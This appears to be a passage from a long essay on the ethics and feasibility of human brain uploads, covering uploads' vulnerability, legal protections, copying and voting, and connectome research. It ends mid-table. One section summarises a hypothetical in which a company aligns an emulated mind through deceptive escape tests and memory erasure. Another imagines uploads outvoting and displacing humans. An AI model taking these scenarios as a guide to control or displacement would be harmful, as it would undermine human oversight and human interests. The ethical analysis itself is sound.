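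A family of uploads can all run at the same speed if they care enough about each other's company. But a son who hasn't been uploaded can't speed up, so his fast mother has to slow down for him. If she normally runs ten times as fast as he does, she gives up nine hours of experience for every hour she spends at his speed. Many parents would gladly do that for a birthday, but few could do it every evening and keep a job among fast colleagues.

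Speed also affects how long skills last. Suppose that half of what an accountant needs to know goes out of date every ten years. If an upload runs at a seventeenth of her rivals' speed, she experiences those ten years as seven months and has a seventeenth as much time to study. She loses her job, can't afford faster hardware, and falls further behind.

If fast uploads did most of the work, people with bodies would be slow by comparison. At the thousand times human speed that Hanson expects of a typical em, ten years of an accountant's career would take less than four days. If accounting changed at the ems' pace, a human student's three-year degree would span three thousand years' worth of change, and about three-quarters of what she learned one Monday would be out of date by the next. Medicine would change more slowly, because treating patients and running experiments would still take time.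 The accounting student's parents could give her very little useful career advice, whether or not they had uploaded.

PopMatters' *Pantheon's House of High-Tech Mirrors* describes a twenty-year jump in *Pantheon*'s second season, after which billions of people have uploaded and are living alongside the embodied as both groups try to coexist. Some of the embodied hate the uploaded enough to turn to violence. The New World's *What happens when tech outpaces ethics?* adds that the uploaded have to slow their speech for people with bodies, who become isolated "relics" of an earlier age.

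An uploaded official could politely slow down to talk to an embodied voter, but that wouldn't give him more time to think. Running at ten times normal speed, she could spend a year of her own time on a new tax law in just over five weeks, then explain it to him slowly. He could ask for a delay, but she would experience it as ten times longer than he did.

Some uploaded people in *Pantheon* want to leave Earth. That might ease the competition for electricity and computers, but it would be hard on parents who had stayed behind. If a daughter moved to even the nearest star beyond the Sun, a parent who sent her a message would wait more than eight years for a reply.

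## What would keep uploaded people free?

An upload who left for another star would still depend on the computer that carried her and on whoever could give it instructions. Most people with bodies are free even though they depend on others for food, electricity and medicine, so whether an upload is free would depend on the kind of dependence she has.

### Vulnerability and the genie

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis proposed a definition of vulnerability in 2013, and Chomanski applies it to emulated minds. B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

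- B lacks something she needs in order to flourish.
- B can get it only from A.
- A is free to withhold it.

Joan needs computing time, only the agency provides it, and the agency can stop at any time. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case of vulnerability and adds that vulnerability comes in degrees. Joan would be less vulnerable if several independent companies could run her, if rules limited when the agency could refuse, or if she needed the computing time less.

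Adults often make themselves vulnerable to friends, lovers and airline pilots, and we don't usually object. Chomanski answers that a passenger chooses to fly, the flight ends, and most people can survive losing a friend. Nobody can ask an upload beforehand whether she wants to exist, and she may depend on others for her survival as long as she lives, like a small child with an adult's mind. (If the upload is the same person as the source, somebody could have asked her, which makes this part of his answer weaker.)

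Chomanski considers whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable by imagining a genie who visits a man called Balthasar. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the genie will also put a device in the child's body that only Balthasar controls. Even after the child grows up, he will be able to use it to change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or to kill the child instantly.

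In the first version of the story, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. In the second version, people are selfish and enjoy hurting one another, so it would be wrong to make the offer or accept it. Inspectors wouldn't help, because they would be cruel too. Our world is somewhere in between, so Balthasar probably wouldn't torture the child, but he might put his own interests first or do harm out of ignorance.

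Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create an emulated mind depends largely on the institutions that restrain those with power over it. Since regulators would be as imperfect as the people who create these minds, he wants institutions that give self-interested people a reason to protect uploads.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the first version. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because she relies on his goodwill. By this argument, the child is dominated even if Balthasar never uses the device. The genie's offer might still be acceptable, since the embryo's only alternative is no life at all. But engineers could often run an upload without giving one person that much power, and in those cases her makers would not have the same excuse.

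### Owning the machine

Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulated people, along with legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because that hardware is in a sense their body. An upload who owned her machine would not need anyone's permission to keep running. She would still have to buy electricity and repairs, but she could probably choose between suppliers.

He also suggests encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Homomorphic encryption already lets a computer calculate with data that the computer's owner cannot read, but it is typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. If Joan costs $10,000 a year to run, a thousandfold increase would make that $10 million. Encryption would stop the agency from reading or precisely editing her mind, but not from switching her off. The agency might still copy the file unread, or restore her from a backup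 after she refused to cooperate. Tamper-resistant hardware could prevent it from restoring her if the hardware kept a record of the latest save and blocked older ones from loading.

Chomanski objects that officials would have to enforce these protections, and that we have no more reason to trust officials than the makers. But every legal right depends on imperfect officials. Homeowners rely on police and judges, and most keep their homes. Cost is a more serious obstacle, because early uploads would need a large share of a data centre. They could own one jointly, as residents own a housing co-operative, but the majority could then do what it liked to anyone who fell out with it.

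### Licences, review boards and voters

If uploads have to live on other people's machines, the law could restrict who may make or run them. One model is the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's 1980 proposal to license parents. A state could refuse a licence to anyone plainly unfit to create an emulated mind. Chomanski objects, drawing on Christopher Freiman's criticism of parental licensing, that politics often influences such decisions more than evidence does. If emulations brought money and prestige, companies would try to take over the licensing office. Licensing only the makers would also not have protected Martin Szabo, whose scan could go to a stranger in a bankruptcy sale, so every later buyer would need a licence too.

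Inspectors could check on uploads after their creation, as child protection workers check on children. Chomanski cites research that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing. He expects inspections to do even less for uploads, because their makers are unlikely to love them as parents love children. The research is discouraging, but it doesn't measure how many parents behave better because they know someone might investigate.

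The philosopher John Basl has complained that research on artificial consciousness lacks the oversight that other research gets. Ethics review boards, which approve experiments on humans, could provide it. Chomanski replies that some scholars are very critical of the boards' record, while others say nobody has a workable way to measure it. The boards' value is therefore uncertain. Their scope is a clearer problem, because a translation agency that runs Joan for profit isn't doing research and wouldn't ask for approval.

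Pettit's followers would rely on democracy, because officials have less freedom to act as they please if citizens can challenge their decisions. Chomanski doubts that voters would study the technical rules this requires, since most know little about even basic policy and might not care about the people the rules would benefit. His doubt is strongest if uploads can't vote. If they could, some voters would know from experience whether the rules worked.

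### Competing for uploads' business

Chomanski prefers to give uploads a choice of protectors. He assumes that they can earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Security firms would then compete for their business, and would look for mistreated uploads because each one is a potential customer. The firms might find secret laboratories by monitoring electricity use. Alternatively, uploads could choose their citizenship, and states would treat them well to attract their taxes. If an upload is the same person as the source, the source could hire a security firm before the scan. Martin could have paid one to take custody of his file if his company failed.

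Chomanski calls these ideas schematic. He admits that states might instead compete to attract laboratories by narrowing what counts as abuse, and says he isn't sure how to prevent this.

The plan works badly for the poor. Suppose Joan is free, earns $10,000 a year and spends it all on her running costs. She cannot pay even $200 for protection. If she asks her clients for $10,200, they can hire another upload who goes without it. Competition between security companies lowers the price of protection, but the poorest workers still face pressure to give it up to compete for work. A state that wants taxes also has no reason to attract someone with nothing to tax. Countries today often sell residence to rich foreigners while turning poor ones away.

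Protection might cost each upload very little if many shared it. If guarding a data centre costs $1 million a year and 100,000 uploads live there, each owes $10 a year. An upload who earned 0.1% more than her running costs could barely afford that. But she would depend on whoever guarded the building, and to leave, she would have to find room on another machine and pay for the move. If she earned $40,000, the top of the range Hanson expects, she could afford to choose between data centres.

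An upload who already has an owner is worse off than a poor one, because she has no wages and her owner can block her calls. Another of Chomanski's proposals would suit her better, though he designed it for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. Outsiders could sue on a victim's behalf and keep part of the damages. He points out that these outsiders would profit from abuse, and suggests that makers' insurers might help to control this. Courts would also have to agree to hear the cases, and under present law they might not.

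The best arrangement for someone like Joan is probably a mix of the two approaches. Taxes would pay for minimum protection, as they do for police, and she would keep the right to move to another host if that protection failed.

### Copying, voting and inspection

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists public rules that Bostrom and Shulman say they are not ready to endorse with confidence. They suggest two principles against discrimination. Two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. So Joan would not lose status by running on silicon or by starting as a copy. Bostrom and Shulman add that beings with equal status may still need different rules, especially about reproduction.

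Suppose that an upload in a country with 100 million voters copies herself so that her numbers double every month, and that each copy can vote. After twenty-seven months there would be 134 million of her, and she could win any election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the copying.

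If a democracy modifies the rule of one person, one vote, all copies of one person could share a single vote. This seems fair when the copies are new and agree about everything, but much less fair ten years later. If it regulates copying instead, every lawful copy could have a full vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass production might have less political power, so that nobody gains by making them. But if the agency had broken the law by starting forty Joans, this would take votes from its victims. A waiting period for all new copies might be kinder, since children also have to wait to vote. The period would have to be measured in calendar time, because a fast upload could experience eighteen years in a week.

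Copying would also strain any guaranteed income. If the government pays each upload $10,000 a year, and one upload and her copies double in number every month, after twenty months it owes them more than $10 billion a year. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. They also want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be good enough, since a company may lack a parent's sympathy for the minds it creates.

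They think nobody should make an emulated mind work without its informed consent if it can give it. But like the critics of docile workers, they don't think consent is always enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also suggest letting earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto changes to it. If the agency made Joan more patient, an unedited Joan could observe the result and demand that the agency reverse it. This would be a good safeguard as long as the agency couldn't keep restarting the unedited Joan until she approved.

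Their most intrusive proposal is to let governments monitor any computer that could house a digital mind, even a privately owned one. Otherwise, someone could secretly imprison, copy or kill people inside it. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then forgets the visit, as in Shulman's plan for arms inspections. Its code could be public so that anyone could check it, much as Eckersley and Sandberg favour open software for emulation.

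This proposal conflicts with Sandberg's. Encryption that protects Joan from her host could also hide a captive from an inspector. If Joan held her own key, she could let the inspector in, but if she refused, the inspector couldn't tell whether she wanted privacy or a captor was answering for her. A government that could look inside every computer would also endanger uploads, because it would know where all of them were.

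*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because they adapt the spirit of human rights declarations to a world where the declarations' basic concepts may not survive. This criticism applies better to rules for alien forms of AI than to rules for uploads, who would start out wanting what humans want.

### Could free uploads displace humans?

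Some writers fear that free digital minds would leave little room for people with bodies. Shulman and Bostrom warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity.

They are partly concerned about "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than any human can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that they confuse one mind that benefits more than a human with many minds that together benefit more. The difference matters for uploads. Joan might enjoy life no more than her daughter does, but if Joan can live well on $10,000 a year and her daughter needs $40,000, the daughter's budget could support four uploads. Anyone trying to maximize happiness would spend the money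 on uploads.

Humans could lose out even if the uploads were kind and shared our values. Suppose a country frees its uploads and gives them votes because that seems just. The uploads multiply, win a majority, and decide that farmland would do more good as a site for power stations and data centres. They might sincerely believe that this helps the greatest number. All of this could happen without a coup, and the humans would be unable to take back the uploads' votes.

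Humans might also find a faster society hard to survive. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could come much more often if society ran at digital speed. A country that has a revolution every fifty years would have one every six months if everything happened a hundred times faster, and someone who lived for eighty calendar years would go through 160 of them.

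There are reasons to expect better treatment. Many early uploads would have human children and would remember having bodies. Bostrom and Shulman also argue that generosity could take few resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Measured by total happiness, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so large.

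But the economy has to grow first. The world produces just over $110 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is less than two dollars for each human. People who accepted the split too early would starve. Until the economy had grown enormously, they would need a guarantee of enough to live on that the upload majority could not repeal. Separate governments could provide this, with humans keeping control of their own countries and uploads governing themselves elsewhere, but Joan would then be a foreigner in her daughter's country.

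These fears support limits on how fast uploads multiply and gain votes, but not letting an agency own Joan, because one translator with her own machine is no threat to humanity. Forbidding cruelty while postponing every other right would not be enough either. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that for digital minds resembling human adults, freedom matters more than protection from harm, and that the right to choose a job, earn money and own property may matter most. Property is the hardest right to reconcile with the fear of displacement, since a few uploads who ran fast and never died could buy a great deal. Taxing large fortunes would be fairer than denying wages to all uploads.

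Some temporary restrictions may still be unfair to the people who bear them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems restricted for public safety might deserve compensation, and that preserving copies of their states would let society compensate them once the danger had passed. The same could apply to uploads. But money can't replace the years a person loses with her children if she is kept in storage while they grow old.

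### The wrong of keeping control

A cautious government might instead let makers keep full control of emulated minds until tests proved them safe. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that this could seriously wrong the minds. Their main example is an imaginary emulation called Emma who undergoes alignment, the process of giving an AI system goals that fit human values.

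In their story, a company called OpenMind makes Emma in 2080 by combining scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. At first she is barely coherent, then her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think clearly, OpenMind puts her in virtual worlds and tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It links unwanted thoughts to stress and fear until she stops having them. It also tests how she behaves when betrayed or bereaved, and gives her an aversion to examining her own values.

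After about ten million subjective years of this stage, which take just under two calendar years, OpenMind starts letting customers use her. Copies go through another ten billion subjective years of testing before the company sells her widely, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs that the company OpenMind does to Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives her, brainwashes her and spies on her thoughts. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Bradley and Saad add that the company would have to rule out wrongs that nobody has thought of, including kinds of suffering that humans can't feel.

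OpenMind might try to make up for all this by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that kindness doesn't cancel a wrong, and that treating a later Emma well does nothing for an earlier Emma the company has deleted. OpenMind might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

A subtler defence is to make Emma want her job. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers give it a joyful desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. Perhaps letting it dive doesn't wrong it. Bradley and Saad doubt this, and they also think Emma's case is different. Sun Probe has its values from the start, whereas OpenMind has to produce Emma's through training she could not have agreed to. Her later consent wouldn't be informed either, because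 the tests depend on deceiving her.

They think that even without certainty that Emma is conscious, a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify what it does, given how many copies it makes and how long those copies spend in testing. We would not accept a 1% risk of serious harm from a soft drink or a flight.

The argument is persuasive about Emma but applies less to Joan. Emma starts as an average of many brains and needs millions of years of correction before she has stable values. A good scan of Joan would already have the values of a sixty-one-year-old woman who never hurt anyone. Her makers would have less reason to retrain her, and a court could judge her by what she did, as it judges everyone else.

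Whoever creates an upload might want to check that the scan worked and that the uploaded person is not dangerously confused. Bradley and Saad hold that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside the prison. Quarantine seems to be an exception. We sometimes confine innocent people who carry a dangerous disease, but only briefly, and we tell them why and look after them. Supervising a new upload for a few weeks could be defensible on the same terms, but those terms would not allow years of secret tests and erased memories.

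Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a global pause on more advanced systems. If that is unrealistic, they would consider narrower bans, more research, legal protection, and a tax that rises with the evidence that a system has moral interests and with how badly its owner treats it. The tax might work for a system that probably feels nothing, but legal protection is much better for an upload like Joan, because a rich owner could simply pay the tax.

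### Three hopeful futures

Hopeful accounts of uploading make very different assumptions about who runs the machines. In "Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal" (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines computers so plentiful that digital people can live wherever a computer can run, including in space. Copying is ordinary, and someone with an urgent job can make a temporary copy, similar to Hanson's spurs. The copy works very fast, then runs slowly in retirement.

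Karnofsky thinks that digital people would be conscious and should have human rights, and that they could use their control over virtual worlds to live extremely well. But he also thinks the technology could be very bad, because a ruler who never aged could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever anything threatened his power. The good outcome therefore depends on digital people getting their rights before anyone gains that kind of control, and he doesn't work out in the essay how they would do that.

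Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) describes the mechanisms in more detail. By the late thirtieth century, most of humanity's descendants are software living in "polises", self-governing communities that each run on well-protected hardware. One polis, Konishi, is deep under the Siberian tundra. Nobody has to earn a living to keep running. A new mind becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and after that nobody can alter it without its consent. The polis software enforces this rule at its deepest level, so no official can make an exception. Citizens can also move to another polis if its values suit them better. This is close to Chomanski's choice of citizenship, except that nobody has to be rich enough to attract a host. One polis copies itself a thousand times, citizens included, and sends the copies to different stars.

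Egan acknowledges that if a citizen goes mad and is too confused to ask for help, nobody can help, and the citizen may suffer for an extremely long time. Bostrom and Shulman's inspectors could notice such a person, but letting them intervene would mean giving someone a power that the polis's founders deliberately left out. The founders also had to write software without serious flaws, because a rule that no official can override is very hard to correct.

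In "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror*, a company called TCKR Systems owns the hardware that runs a simulated seaside town, where the dead can live for ever and the living can visit for five hours a week. Yorkie, who has been paralysed since a car crash at twenty-one, meets Kelly, who is dying of cancer. The law lets people end their lives and move there permanently, but only with a relative's approval, and Yorkie's family refuses. Kelly marries Yorkie to be able to sign the approval. After some hesitation, Kelly chooses to join her, and they drive off together, young and healthy.

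Nobody copies the residents, sells them or makes them work. They can turn off pain, and Yorkie says anyone can leave whenever they like, but for her leaving means ceasing to exist. The episode never mentions another company that could take her, and it doesn't explain who pays the bills or what would happen if TCKR went bankrupt. It ends with a robot arm placing small glowing devices among thousands of others in a server room. Yorkie and Kelly are about as vulnerable as Joan by Vrousalis's definition, and they are happy because the company treats them well. A legal right to move to another host, with enough money set aside to pay for it, would make their happiness much safer without changing anything else in the town.

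## How close is anyone to emulating a human brain?

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Scientists have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but less than a millionth of a human brain. They have not turned a map of any animal's brain into a program that does everything the animal does. Experts' guesses about when someone will emulate a human range from a few decades to about a century from now.

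### What scientists have mapped

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. The FlyWire connectome, which an international team published in 2024, covers the brain of one adult female fruit fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced most of the cells, but people spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes.

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That volume has nearly as many neurons as the whole fly brain and about ten times as many synapses. The figures in the table come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

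| Animal | Neurons | Largest piece mapped synapse by synapse | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | 100% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | 100% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 16,000 cells | 0.00007% |

The last two maps are also much rougher than the fly's. Surgeons removed the human sample from a patient's temporal lobe during an epilepsy operation, and its images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 one-terabyte drives). Software found the cells, but the first release included only 104 that an expert had checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million people a year of full-time work. Images of the whole brain would fill at least two billion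 one-terabyte drives before compression.

### The falling price of a mouse map

Those numbers are based on people continuing to check neurons by hand. Schons, who worked on the 2025 survey, remembers finding brain emulation "absurd" in 2023 for much the same reason. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take twenty electron microscopes five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take seventeen years.

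In an essay published in January 2026, Schons put the cost at about $100 million and the time at about five years. That is at least seventy times cheaper, and nearly all of the saving is in proofreading. It depends on three techniques:

- **Expansion microscopy** soaks brain tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times. Light microscopes, which are cheaper and can show several colours, can then see details that used to need an electron microscope.
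- **Protein barcodes**, from the non-profit laboratory E11 Bio, make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. Coloured antibodies stick to these, so a computer can tell that two fragments of the same colour belong to one cell even if it has lost the thread between them.
- **PATHFINDER**, an AI tool that Google Research released in May 2025, traces neurons and corrects the tracing, at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour.

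The new estimate is plausible but optimistic. E11 Bio tested its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, and a whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger. At PATHFINDER's speed, a whole mouse brain would take almost seven million hours, so a five-year project would need the equivalent of 150 systems running continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves give a wider range for a full mouse programme, from $100 million to around $1 billion.

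A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. If the $100 million estimate for mapping a mouse brain is right and costs rise in proportion to volume, mapping a human brain would cost about $300 billion, which no company would pay to get one translator. But the price per neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, and it would need to keep dropping before anyone could scan people like Joan as a business.

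E11 Bio's barcodes are proteins that neurons have to make themselves, so scientists must deliver the genes for them while the brain is alive. A storage company that receives Joan's brain after her death can't add barcodes. Unless she had gene therapy throughout her brain before she died, her scan would have to rely on the other two techniques.

### Why a wiring map is not an emulation

Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, yet forty years later nobody has a program that reproduces everything it does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also learn which smells mean danger, go to sleep, and search for mates.

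Emulation is difficult partly because a connectome shows which neurons touch but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 a team activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

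Scientists could fill such gaps by recording a brain while it is alive and then mapping it. The MICrONS team did this for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even the worm. In a mouse, light scatters so much that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so of the brain. In human patients, surgeons have recorded about a hundred neurons with one probe for ten to twenty minutes.

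For a brain the size of a mouse's or larger, software will have to infer each neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the rules in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where scientists can check the answers, and then applying them to bigger brains. Inferring behavior this way would be essential for Joan, whose preserved brain has no activity to record.

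More computing power would not make up for the lack of a human connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Schons describes a simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China, who ran 86 billion model neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Without a connectome, the researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would hold about two million neurons on average. The model has as many neurons as a person, but none of that author's memories, because the scan could not detect the connections that store them.

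### The emulated fly of March 2026

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. In the company's video, a fly follows a taste trail towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined existing models of a fly's brain and body. One member, Philip Shiu, had used the FlyWire connectome to build the brain model with other colleagues, and they published it in 2024. Each neuron in the model adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Its builders adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and 91% of the 164 predictions they tested against experiments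 were correct. This is impressive for such a simple model, and good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about feeding and grooming.

The rest of the simulated fly's behavior depends less on its wiring. A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. Eon used a handful, and its engineers set by hand how much each affects turning or speed. The leg movements come from separate software that earlier researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. Eon calls the fly's vision "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The model also mostly leaves out learning, hormones and hunger, so eating would presumably not make the fly less attracted to the banana.

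Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour. Eon's fly does this in part when it decides to groom, but not when it moves its legs. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. A stronger test would be whether a model built from one fly's brain could predict that fly's habits. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits such as how often they turn left, and these differences last for days. An upload has to capture such individual differences, because a company that wants Joan's knowledge of Russian can't get it from a model of an average human brain.

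### Mandelbaum's objections

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that a connectome could ever be enough to emulate a brain, because it leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons work. These chemicals can silence a whole circuit or make it fire in bursts. Hormones such as testosterone, which affect aggression, come partly from outside the brain. A sedative can calm an agitated person, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

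He thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with a dilemma. If the mind depends on details smaller than neurons, engineers will have to scan and model far more than the wiring, perhaps down to individual molecules, which he considers unworkable for the foreseeable future. If consciousness depends on biology itself, no amount of detail in a computer model will produce it.

For the second possibility, he draws on the philosopher Ned Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. When asked for all of them, they can name only three or four. But if a signal picks out any one row just after the letters vanish, they can name three or four from that row. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, though most never became available for thought or speech. If so, consciousness involves more than making information available to the rest of the mind, contrary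 to one leading theory. However, people might have seen most of the letters only vaguely until the signal drew their attention to a row. Even if Block is right about the letters, a different theory that computers could satisfy might explain the result. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

He also argues that an upload without feelings might do nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a mind that wants nothing has no reason to start work. If so, the translation agency would have a reason to care whether Joan feels anything, which it otherwise doesn't. But the argument seems wrong about any emulation that works. When the living Joan picked up a manual, activity in her brain moved her hand. If the model reproduces that activity, it will send the same commands, whether or not it feels anything. If it doesn't send them,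 the engineers have left out something that affects behaviour, which is the first objection again.

The best reply to that objection is to model the chemistry too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* argues that the level of detail required affects how soon emulation arrives, but probably not whether it does, because existing methods could be developed to map the important molecules directly. Expansion microscopy can already show about twenty kinds of protein in one sample. Engineers also wouldn't need the exact amount of serotonin in Joan's brain on the day she died. People remain themselves when antidepressants change their serotonin, so a typical level would probably be enough, as long as the model included the locations and functions of the receptors.

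This reply works better against the claim that emulation is impossible than against the claim that it is far off. Twenty proteins is a small fraction of the thousands at a synapse, and nobody knows which ones matter. The reply also depends on the preserved brain still containing the necessary molecules. If they are missing, better microscopes won't help the people already in storage.

### What experts expect

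Schons thinks the first emulations of flies or young fish could arrive within years, and a human one "likely in the next few decades". Mandelbaum cites an older estimate by Sandberg, who gave even odds of human emulation by 2064. Both forecasts come from people who have spent a long time on the subject, which people who think the technology is hopeless seldom do.

In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists, similar questions. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and the strength of its synapses. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for a successful emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

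Scientists who find the subject silly may have ignored the survey invitation, and all three authors are sympathetic to brain preservation. Both facts would tend to make the results too hopeful, so it is striking that the date is as late as 2125. But expertise on neurons doesn't make someone good at predicting what microscopes and software will cost in fifty years. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have also surveyed physicians. Their opinions help in judging whether hospitals would cooperate with preservation, but most doctors have no special knowledge of whether a scanned brain would run as an emulation.

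The most optimistic answers come from people who preserve bodies and brains. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* surveyed 22 of them, out of 46 invited in spring 2025. On average they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, compared with 53% for rebuilding the brain with molecular machines and 23% for repairing its cells. They were told to assume that the storage organisations survive and that technology advances as far as it ever will, and a single revival would count as success. A customer's chances would therefore be well below 62%, even if the practitioners are right. Their careers give them a reason to be hopeful, and staff of Alcor and Nectome, which both work on preservation, helped write the paper.

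These forecasts disagree partly because they are about different obstacles. Schons's essay relies heavily on the clear downward trend in the cost of brain maps. There is no similar trend for working out how a neuron behaves from its structure, because nobody has done it for a whole animal. A map of a human brain by the 2060s seems plausible, but a working emulation of a particular person by then seems much less likely. A convincing emulation of a worm or fly in the next ten years would be a good reason to expect a human emulation sooner.

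### Companies that preserve brains

People dying now won't live to see any of these dates, but several organisations offer to store their brains until then. Alcor cools its customers to very low temperatures, using chemicals that limit damage from ice. Nectome, an American startup, has worked on a method that first pumps a fixative through the brain's blood vessels. The fixative preserves the brain's structure within minutes but makes biological revival far harder, so the method suits people who hope for emulation. In 2018 it won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's brain so that judges could still trace its connections under an electron microscope.

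That year Nectome took refundable deposits of $10,000 for places on a waiting list. It hoped to connect terminally ill customers to a machine while they were still alive, under California's assisted-dying law. A co-founder told MIT Technology Review that the procedure was "100 percent fatal". After the publicity, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research contract with the company. The university said that nobody knew whether any method preserves all the molecules involved in memory, which is essentially Mandelbaum's first objection.

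Nectome's reason for wanting to start early was sound, because a brain begins to decay as soon as blood stops flowing. In the biostasis survey, most respondents' best guess was that a cooled brain would last between a few hours and a few days before it became impossible to trace 95% of its synapses, even with perfect technology. Organisations therefore try to have a team at the bedside, ready to begin within ten minutes of legal death. Respondents named distance from such a team as one of the most likely causes of failure, along with badly performed procedures and methods that may not be good enough even when carried out well.

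These organisations can honestly promise only careful storage. They can't test a revival, so they look for indirect signs of success. In the survey, 81% of those who answered said that traceable connections in enough samples would convince them that a person's identity and most of their memories had probably survived. The other 19% said that no such measurement could convince them.

If the neuroscientists' median date is right, a customer preserved in 2026 would wait about a century. The staff who made the promises would be dead by then, so the customer also has to trust whoever holds the brain to decide whether to scan it and who can run the emulation.

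## How likely are ownership and military use, compared with better futures?

Someone who pays to have her brain stored in 2026 might wake up as somebody's property. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is, but breaking the question into steps shows which ones people disagree about.

Companies and armies could control most uploads for a long time only if four things happened: somebody got a human emulation working, employers or armies wanted emulated workers or soldiers in large numbers, law and custom failed to protect the uploads, and that failure lasted, say, more than twenty calendar years.

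The table multiplies invented probabilities for each of two imaginary forecasters, one fairly relaxed and one worried. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Relaxed forecaster | Worried forecaster | Worried figure divided by relaxed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation works by 2150 | 30% | 60% | 2 |
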